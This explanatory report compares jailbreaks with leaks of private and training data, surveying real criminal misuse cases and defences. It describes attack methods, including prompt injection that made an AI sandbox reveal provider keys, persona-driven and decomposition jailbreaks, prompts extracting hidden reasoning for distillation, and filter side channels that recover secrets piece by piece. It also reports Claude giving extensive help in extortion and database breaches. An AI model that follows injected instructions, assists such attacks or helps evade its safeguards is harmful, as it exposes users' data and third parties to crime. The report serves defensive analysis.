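Both competitions used models that companies have since replaced. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the indirect competition several times up to August 2026 and has added a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

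### What software outside the model can stop

Data theft through an agent can fail even when the model is fooled. If Grok's browsing tool could have opened only sites the user had approved, the encrypted instructions might still have fooled the model, but it couldn't have sent the data to the attacker's address. The same limit would have made no difference on Gemini, where the attacker was the user and wanted an answer from the model.

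The hospital scenario in the first competition could have had a similar safeguard. The agent could look up any of 100 patients, and participants had to get the model to break a rule in its system prompt against opening anyone's record but the current user's. A real hospital's database could check who is logged in and return only that person's record, whatever the model requested. Some prohibited actions would be just as easy to block. In another scenario, participants tried to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. A shop could prevent that sale by checking the buyer's age before taking payment.

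Adversa AI argues that every control needed to contain its attack belongs outside the model, such as asking the user before an agent contacts a new site. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the surrounding system, because training alone left every model they tested open to some attacks. Such controls can also be bypassed. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data past a list of approved sites by using a Microsoft service on the list. But Microsoft could find and close those routes without first solving prompt injection.

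Harmful advice has no equivalent route to close, because the attacker is the user and the service exists to answer users. An output classifier sits outside the model, as a database permission check does. But the permission check depends only on who is requesting which record, while the classifier has to classify text by its meaning, and encryption was enough to defeat it on Gemini. The closest equivalent to a permission check for advice is restricting who may use the model at all, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but that also keeps out many people with harmless questions. If an attacker wants a jailbroken agent to carry out a cyberattack itself, the company can limit the agent's tools, but the attacker may still be able to copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere.

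Access controls can protect a customer's mailbox, but not a stranger's phone number that the model has memorized, because the weights contain no record of who is entitled to see it. To keep the model from revealing the number, a company has to rely on refusals and filters, as it does to keep the model from writing malware.

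## Whether real attackers treat the two as one target

Criminals and spies who use language models often want both help that models are supposed to refuse and private data, sometimes in the same operation. In the cases AI companies have published, they have used models to write malware and sort stolen files, and they have stolen access to models. They took the private data from other organisations' computers, not from a model's weights, and there is little sign that they query models for memorized phone numbers.

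Much of this evidence comes from companies' reports on accounts they have banned. A company can't see what people do with an open model on their own computers, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. Researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, show that an attack is possible but not whether criminals use it.

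### Stolen access and forbidden images

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an AI service. Anyone who copies the key can use the model, and the customer gets the bill. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code by mistake.

The clearest case of criminals combining stolen keys with a way past safeguards is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. It sued ten unidentified people that December and named four of them the following February. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. Users generated the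 content, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

The network collected keys that customers had exposed in public. Microsoft says that making the images also took deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* likewise says the complaint alleges both stolen keys and "technical circumvention measures". Microsoft's complaint describes proxies, which are servers that relay requests to a model. One defendant's proxy apparently ran on stolen Google keys, so the problem wasn't limited to Microsoft. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and they don't include details of exactly how the bypass worked.

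A stolen key gave the network free access under somebody else's name, but the service's filters still applied, so the network used the bypass to get around them. If Microsoft had only improved its filters, the keys would still have been worth money to people with ordinary requests.

According to Anthropic, by 2026 some criminal groups were seeking only access to AI. They can sell a stolen key, run their own attacks at the owner's expense, or use the owner's identity to conceal their own. Using the owner's identity weakens account monitoring because the suspicious requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, much as they do after a prompt injection.

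Attackers can also hide by spreading requests over many accounts they have opened themselves, so that each account's record contains only part of what they are doing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used free software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one pool. Another group tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

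Buyers of stolen access can become victims too. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which it then sold to other resellers. Zhou and colleagues include such intermediaries among their six classes of adversary, because a reseller can read everything that passes through it and the customer can't verify which model is answering.

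Britain's NCSC partly blamed resellers for a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency warned on 24 November that attackers were using software frameworks that let AI agents carry out hacking operations, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker with an open model doesn't need a stolen key and often doesn't need a jailbreak. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

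### Using models to steal data from other organisations

In a 2025 extortion campaign, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate nearly every part of the attacks. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account that Claude helped decide which data to steal and analysed victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand. The criminal wanted both harmful output and other people's data, but got only the output from the model and took the data from the victims' networks.

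Anthropic's 2026 cases follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used Claude to search for exposed passwords and keys, break into companies and copy their databases. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets developers had left in them. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

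These attackers also stole AI keys from the companies they broke into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. So a conventional breach gave them more access to a model, which helped them with the next breach. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

Anthropic describes the break-ins in detail but doesn't explain how the attackers got Claude to cooperate. They may have used jailbreaks, but many of the tasks, such as writing a script to export a database, are also ordinary programming work. So although Claude gave the attackers a lot of harmful help, these cases don't show how often criminals need to get past a refusal to obtain it.

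Google reports that several state-linked groups told Gemini they were security experts to make their requests for help finding vulnerabilities look legitimate. One claimed to be auditing a router. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking". It is simpler than many attacks in the research literature, which supports the criticism that researchers have focused too much on attackers with advanced optimization methods. The method doesn't always work. Gemini refused to build prohibited tools for one Chinese group that used it several days a week.

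Some malware calls a model while it runs. HONESTCUE, for example, prompts Gemini to write code that downloads and starts a second program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that these prompts probably wouldn't look malicious to anyone unaware that they came from malware. The attacker gets a useful component without a jailbreak, much as in a decomposition attack. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, does try to get past Gemini's filters by giving the model a harmless role. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. It can also record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern.

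Another campaign used chatbots' own websites to spread malware. The attackers got ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots to produce realistic instructions for fixing a computer problem, with a malicious command among the steps. They then used the services' sharing feature to create public links to the conversations, and advertised the links. Anyone who followed the instructions on a Mac could install software that steals files, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The output of one session infected other people's computers, whereas Google has argued that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session.

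### Prompt injection as a way to steal AI keys

A Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms began targeting AI companies in 2026. One of them ran an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI systems. The group planted instructions that made the sandbox reveal the credentials it held, including keys for several AI providers. It then switched to using the stolen keys for its attacks and continued to target the same company along with unrelated organisations.

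This is the best recorded example of criminals attacking an AI system for both kinds of gain. They used prompt injection to get secret keys, then used the keys to get a model's help at someone else's expense. These were still separate steps. The company had put the keys in the sandbox, and getting them out didn't remove the model's refusals.

The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure, adapting one successful method to each. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes and failed every time. Other attackers have used prompt injection to steal keys from companies that run LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many models.

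Criminals have also attacked LiteLLM without manipulating a model. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several software projects, including LiteLLM. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the group hid a program for stealing cloud credentials in the projects' code, then made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. Google thought attackers had made no breakthrough against the security of leading models and were targeting the surrounding software instead. Anthropic's sandbox case is broadly consistent with this, since the valuable secrets were in the software around the model.

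### Copying a model's abilities

Some attackers send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. They aren't looking for a particular forbidden answer or a particular person's data. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but AI companies prohibit customers from using distillation to build a competitor.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way. The table gives its counts for the five whose campaigns it measured.

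| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Part of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | A fixed instruction made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up captured reasoning for use in training |
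| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' saved sessions |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 900 a day, which might not look unusual for a busy company's software. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

Anthropic is accusing direct competitors, and it publishes only a small sample of their techniques, so outsiders can't check most of the attributions. Google has reported similar attempts against Gemini by private companies and researchers around the world, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. In 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, so copying seems to be mainly a commercial activity.

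Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, was a valuable part of what the copiers wanted. Anthropic hides or summarizes this text because it is useful for training a competitor. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This is very similar to a search for jailbreaks, and a successful prompt also produced information that the developer meant to keep secret. However, Claude writes its reasoning afresh for each request, so these prompts were not recovering memorized text.

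The view that both problems are leaks of information fits copying better than most other crimes in these reports. Much of the harvested material concerned coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, so Claude would probably give most of the individual answers to any customer, and the loss comes from combining them. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on such answers can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if few of the answers concern those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, so copying could eventually make harmful help easier to get without anyone jailbreaking Claude.

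Google Threat Intelligence Group says copying doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI service. This is true of the technique, but Anthropic's cases include serious breaches of users' privacy. In ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought its own Kimi model was answering. One customer was an engineer whose requests contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed credentials for a Russian government database. In both cases, the company running the service exposed data that it could get without attacking a model.

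### Services that sell unrestricted models

An underground service called Xanthorox advertised its own private AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's summary of such services describes the commercial models as jailbroken, so Xanthorox's customers were paying someone else to get around the models' refusals.

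Google explains why services like Xanthorox create a market for stolen keys, though it doesn't say that Xanthorox used them. A seller with many customers needs a lot of access and loses accounts whenever a company detects the misuse. Attackers meet this demand by searching for badly secured AI software and copying the keys stored in it.

A seller can also avoid refusals by sending sensitive requests to another company's model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at transmitting and at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developers had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. They later changed the service to send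 biology questions to more permissive models from the start.

The customers here were mostly academic researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim they were building a weapon. They wanted help with biology and had no apparent interest in other people's data. Zhipu similarly gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. People who want forbidden help from a model seem willing to switch models if that is easier than finding a jailbreak.

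People may also buy and sell the jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's concern that without well-paid reporting channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on a black market. That concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how many jailbreaks criminals buy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking.

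### No recorded theft of training data

The cases differ in how attackers manipulated the model and in what else they exploited. Where attackers took data, the table also gives its source.

| Case | What the attackers wanted | How they handled the model | Other weakness or fraud | Where they got data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Money, and sexual images for customers | Bypassed its safeguards | Exposed customer keys | Public sources, for the keys |
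| ShinyHunters affiliates | Data for sale and extortion | Anthropic doesn't say | Stolen credentials and insecure software | Victims' databases |
| Attack on the AI sandbox | AI keys and an unreleased model | Prompt injection | Live keys inside the sandbox | The AI company's systems |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude | Reasoning and technical skills | Made it reveal hidden reasoning | Fake accounts | Claude's new answers |
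| Xanthorox | Money from selling hacking help | Jailbroke commercial models | Google doesn't say | None reported |

None of Anthropic's 2026 cyber, biology or copying cases involves somebody extracting memorized training text. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group includes a table of AI-related techniques it has seen attackers use, arranged by MITRE ATLAS. The table lists jailbreaks and attacks on AI software but not training-data extraction. A criminal case of such extraction could still exist outside these reports or have gone unnoticed.

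Broader counts of misuse don't show whether attackers treat harmful outputs and security vulnerabilities as one target. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But Anthropic chose the accounts because they had broken its rules on hacking, so someone who only asked for memorized phone numbers might not be in the sample.

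The best-known collection of jailbreaks shared online has a similar limit. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from websites and online communities. Many are general templates to which users can add any request. The researchers tested the prompts with their own set of forbidden questions, including some about violating privacy. The collection therefore doesn't show what share of the people using the prompts wanted personal or training data.

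One likely reason for the missing cases is that extraction yields too little data. In the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues couldn't choose whose details appeared, and they expected even a well-funded attacker to get only about a gigabyte. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a thousand times as much from one company. A stolen customer database also has the names, addresses and card numbers already organized. Much memorized text came from public web pages, so a buyer would have less reason to pay for it.

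Criminals also have easier ways to get personal data. Anthropic (2025) lists a case in which an attacker used AI to analyse stealer logs, records that malware has copied from infected computers, and to build profiles of victims. In 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to build a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement. The activist filled it with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks and from break-ins, and visitors could look people up by name. Claude helped write the software, but the search engine didn't need any personal data memorised by the model.

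Storm-2139's members knew how to get past a model's safeguards, but they seem to have used ordinary sources when they wanted personal details. After Microsoft sued, some of them published information about the company's lawyers. A post that Microsoft reproduced mentions work profiles and contact details from PDF documents.

Poor detection could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds cases through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. A request to continue an old web page might not alert any of them, and the person whose number appears in the answer would probably never find out. If the attacker used an open model, no company would be watching. Large-scale extraction from a hosted model should be easier to notice because it takes many queries, although the copying campaigns show that attackers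 can make millions of queries before a company stops them.

Low yield and cheaper data seem a sufficient explanation for organised criminals, but a less convincing one for a stalker who wants one person's number. The stalker might need only a few queries, would have no reason to sell the result, and would be unlikely to appear in a report on the year's most notable threats.

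## Which defences work against both

A company that wants to keep its model from outputting either malware or memorized phone numbers can act on the model's answers, its weights or the service around it. Developers publish far more test results for defences against harmful answers than for defences against leaks of training data.

### Refusal training

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because the model itself turns the request down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, since followed by Fable 5.2, reports that with the classifiers switched off, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests in seven languages and refused none of a matching set of harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, it gave harmless answers to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The system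 prompt therefore prevented about nine in ten of the harmful answers, but companies that build their own products on the model have to write their own prompts.

Some of the failures are debatable. In one case the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic, which graded strictly on purpose, counted answers like this as harmful, though drug charities give similar advice.

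Refusals were less reliable when the model worked as an agent. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool and 85.7% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer.

A refusal can be very weak protection for memorized text. Six garbled requests were enough to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal to reproduce *1984*. Developers also seem to test for this less than for prompt injection. Anthropic's card of over 200 pages has several sections on prompt injection, but none of its headings mentions memorized training text.

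### Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. The first version used two classifiers, one that read the user's request and one that read the answer without seeing the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this separation by scattering a harmful request through innocent material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the question.

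The replacement reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. That is about half the rate, but the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be luck. The time testers needed is slightly stronger evidence that the replacement is better. The only jailbreak of it that worked on all eight test questions took 100 hours to find, while four such jailbreaks of the older system took 27 hours on average.

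Running a separate classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a probe that uses activations the model already produces. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. This cut the compute required 40-fold. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the first version. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would mean 5,000 interruptions instead of 38,000.

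More than 1,700 hours of testing found no jailbreak that made the model answer all eight weapons questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An intermediate version had also withstood its bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

A jailbreak that gets through may also make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks of the kind that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The drop varies a lot between jailbreaks, and the ones FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduced its performance very little.

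These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would let a phone number through. A company could add a classifier for phone numbers, which are easy to recognize. But the digits don't show whether the number belongs to a plumber who advertises it or to somebody hiding from a violent former partner.

Classifiers that detect hacking also protect some personal data indirectly. Anthropic lists copying stolen data off its owner's devices among the uses it always tries to block. Blocking this helps people whose records are in company databases, where real attackers have been getting personal data.

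### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous an exchange looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Harmful and harmless requests have overlapping scores, so a stricter setting catches more attacks but also interrupts more ordinary work. A safety margin is a deliberately strict setting, like a fence set back from a cliff so that someone who climbs over it is still not at the edge.

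Among hacking requests, Anthropic wants to block ransomware outright. It also blocks exploit writing because it can't yet tell which users are professional testers doing it legitimately. Fable 5 also blocked much of the low-risk searching for flaws that other tools can already find, and some ordinary debugging. A weak jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer than it is will usually get the attacker help with only these low-risk tasks.

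The safety margin also makes the model less useful to people who aren't attacking it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, taking it from second place to 94th. Blocked requests usually go to an older Claude model, which reduces the loss. On another test, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, although the two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

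A developer can narrow the margin with more work, as Anthropic did for biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with outside experts and retrained it, which reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Some of this diversion is unavoidable because harmless and harmful work can be identical. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

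The stricter settings seem to make attacks harder. SC Media reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts at hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that worked on one task each and no universal jailbreak. An outside test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tried 7,826 harmful requests on the same two models. Both resisted most of the attacks but were more vulnerable than the overall totals suggested.

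Splitting a task into innocent parts still works to some extent. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and couldn't get a complete exploit from it. In ten sessions, its testers broke the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and explanations, without mentioning the target. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well alone, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it reports no test of this.

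### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because it was tested against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who could see what failed and adapt. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and they got past all 12.

Two of the defences were prompts. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after any outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. The success rate was as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks, but it rose above 95% for both defences when the attacker could adapt.

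Later results are similar. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that attackers who adapted could reduce the share of jailbreaks that detectors caught to nearly zero, and that harmless prompts that sounded malicious set off false alarms. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that filters that use much less compute than the model can't catch everything, and that the same weakness exposed both forbidden answers and copyrighted text. A probe may partly avoid this limit because it uses the results of the model's own computation.

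Researchers have since begun testing defences against attackers that adapt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second model as the attacker, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) gives attackers up to ten rounds against each defence and notes that such tests of web agents are still limited in scope.

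Anthropic's results for prompt injection depend heavily on the choice of test. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 against a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its competitions. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% in coding tasks. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%.

Gray Swan then tested 40 coding scenarios with an attacker that learns, allowing it 200 attempts at each, and it broke 31. When Anthropic added probes that check incoming text for hidden instructions, the attacker still broke 18. The attacker had trained against earlier Claude models, so one trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better. But a real attacker would seldom get 200 attempts at a system they could study in advance.

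Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, lost only seven scenarios without the probes and five with them. Greater ability evidently doesn't automatically make a model more resistant to prompt injection.

Defences against prompt injection are among the few that directly address both problems. An instruction hidden in an email might tell an agent to send out the user's files or delete a company's backups, and a probe that detects the instruction stops either action. The probe doesn't help when the user asks for malware or a memorized phone number.

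### Filters that block training text

A verbatim filter compares the model's output with an index of known documents and withholds any sufficiently long match. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an option that checks each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub. Google's filter against reciting books similarly interrupted the extraction from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

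The difficulty is choosing how long a match has to be. A filter that blocks matches of at least 50 tokens, the threshold Nasr and colleagues used to identify memorized text, would cause few false alarms and stop a copied page of a novel. But a name and a phone number may take up only 15 tokens, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many common phrases.

Small changes to the output can defeat the filter too. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. The model still produced memorized text with slight alterations, sometimes without anyone trying to get around the filter.

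A verbatim filter can also reveal information about the training data it is meant to protect. Suppose somebody tests whether a certain letter was in the training data by asking the model to repeat its text, and the filter cuts the answer off. The interruption shows that the letter is in the filter's index, even if the model hasn't memorized any of it. This is membership inference, and the filter makes it far more certain than the model's behaviour alone would.

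Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, took this further and recovered secret keys from the training data, even though the model had not memorized them. The filter's reactions let an attacker check a guess piece by piece. Guessing seven missing digits of a phone number all at once could take ten million tries, but confirming them one at a time would take at most 70.

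A company can reduce the problem by indexing only documents whose presence is not secret. This works better for public code and published books than for private letters. The same side effect could be useful evidence for a novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book without permission.

Against harmful output, a verbatim filter would stop only copied text, such as a weapons manual that the model recited word for word.

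### Cleaning the training data

Removing repeated text from training data is the simplest way to reduce memorization. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage appearing ten times in the training data roughly a thousand times as often as one appearing once.

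Anthropic removes duplicates from Claude's training data, though its system card doesn't report how much this reduces leaks of that data. Deduplication has no real effect on the model's ability to help with harmful requests, because the model can still learn from the one remaining copy of a chemistry textbook.

Filtering goes further by removing whole subjects from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without documents on dangerous biology. The models showed little knowledge of that subject but did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. By contrast, removing refusals from a much larger open model had cost less than $5.

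The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search engine would need other safeguards. Filtering also requires separating the dangerous subject from everything else, which seems feasible for some kinds of virology but much less so for malware.

Some personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, are easier to find because they have a recognizable format. But in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that when they removed some people's details and retrained the model, it could begin to reveal other people's details that it hadn't revealed before. A developer who deletes one person's number on request would therefore have to test whether the retrained model reveals anyone else's.

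### Differentially private training

Training normally adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions on each batch of text. Differentially private training limits how much any one passage can change the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment, so the finished model depends very little on whether that passage was included.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained privately from the start. Its guarantee covers stretches of 1,024 tokens with an ε of at most 2, so including a stretch in the training data can make an output at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Although this bound may seem loose, Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training documents.

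Training this way greatly reduced the model's quality. Google put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. No developer of a leading commercial model appears to train this way, and customers would be unlikely to accept such a loss of quality to protect strangers.

The guarantee is also weaker for a phone number that appears on many pages, and it barely affects harmful knowledge that is widely published.

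### Unlearning

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can do it after training, when somebody asks for their data to be erased or a test reveals a dangerous skill. If the model then answers badly, the unlearning may have removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a way to tell whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then tested it on the rest. The facts were unrelated, so learning some gave no help in guessing the others. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so it must still have had most of the facts.

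Hazardous knowledge can also remain in a model after unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of an unlearned model's dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples.

Hiding information without removing it from the model may be good enough on a hosted service, where users can't change the weights, but it is little use for a model that anyone can download. It may also fail to satisfy a law that requires the developer to erase personal data, because the data may still be in the model.

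Unlearning can draw attention to what it removes. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who can compare a model before and after a deletion can sometimes tell whose record was deleted. The experiments used small classifiers, but companies often keep old versions of a language model available alongside new ones, which makes the same comparison possible.

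### Limits, identity checks and permissions

Rate limits slow any attack that needs many attempts, including most automated jailbreaks and large-scale extraction. But attackers can get around a limit by spreading their requests over many accounts, as Alibaba did.

Limits on attempts also help less where a defence is already weak. In Gray Swan's coding test with the probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 98% of the scenarios. Only 18 of 40 broke, so a few scenarios must have been much easier than average, and a lower limit would do little to protect those.

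Identity checks let a developer offer risky help to some people and withhold it from others. Anthropic runs one verification programme for life scientists and another for security professionals, who get versions of Claude with looser safeguards. This is sensible because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request. The approach doesn't work for memorized data, because a biologist who passes an identity check may have a good reason to ask about a virus but still has no right to a stranger's phone number. The checks also require users to hand over personal information.

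Permissions on files and tools are the strongest protection for data outside the weights, since they can still block access when an attacker has fooled the model. Claude Code now combines a permission check with a probe by default. The probe inspects incoming text, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

### Keeping conversations to catch attackers

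Some attacks, such as decomposition attacks, show up only when many requests are examined together. To catch them, Anthropic began in June requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, including customers whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retention didn't change for consumer accounts, because the company already kept those conversations.

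Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N, the jailbreak that Ahmed and colleagues used to extract books from an earlier Claude model. Monitoring for it could therefore catch both people seeking malware and people seeking memorized text. It would probably miss a stalker who needs only a few queries.

Stored conversations are private data. By default nobody at Anthropic can read them, but a small group of reviewers can open those that its systems flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

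A court can override a company's policy of deleting chat logs. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case, which was partly about leaked training text, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. That November, the court ordered the company to give the other side's lawyers 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had already conceded that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep such records. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative designed with more than 100 customers, and restored the old terms for eligible customers until the alternative was ready. The customer can store the conversations in its own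 cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

That should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. It looks weaker if the customer itself is responsible, and Anthropic doesn't explain what would happen then.

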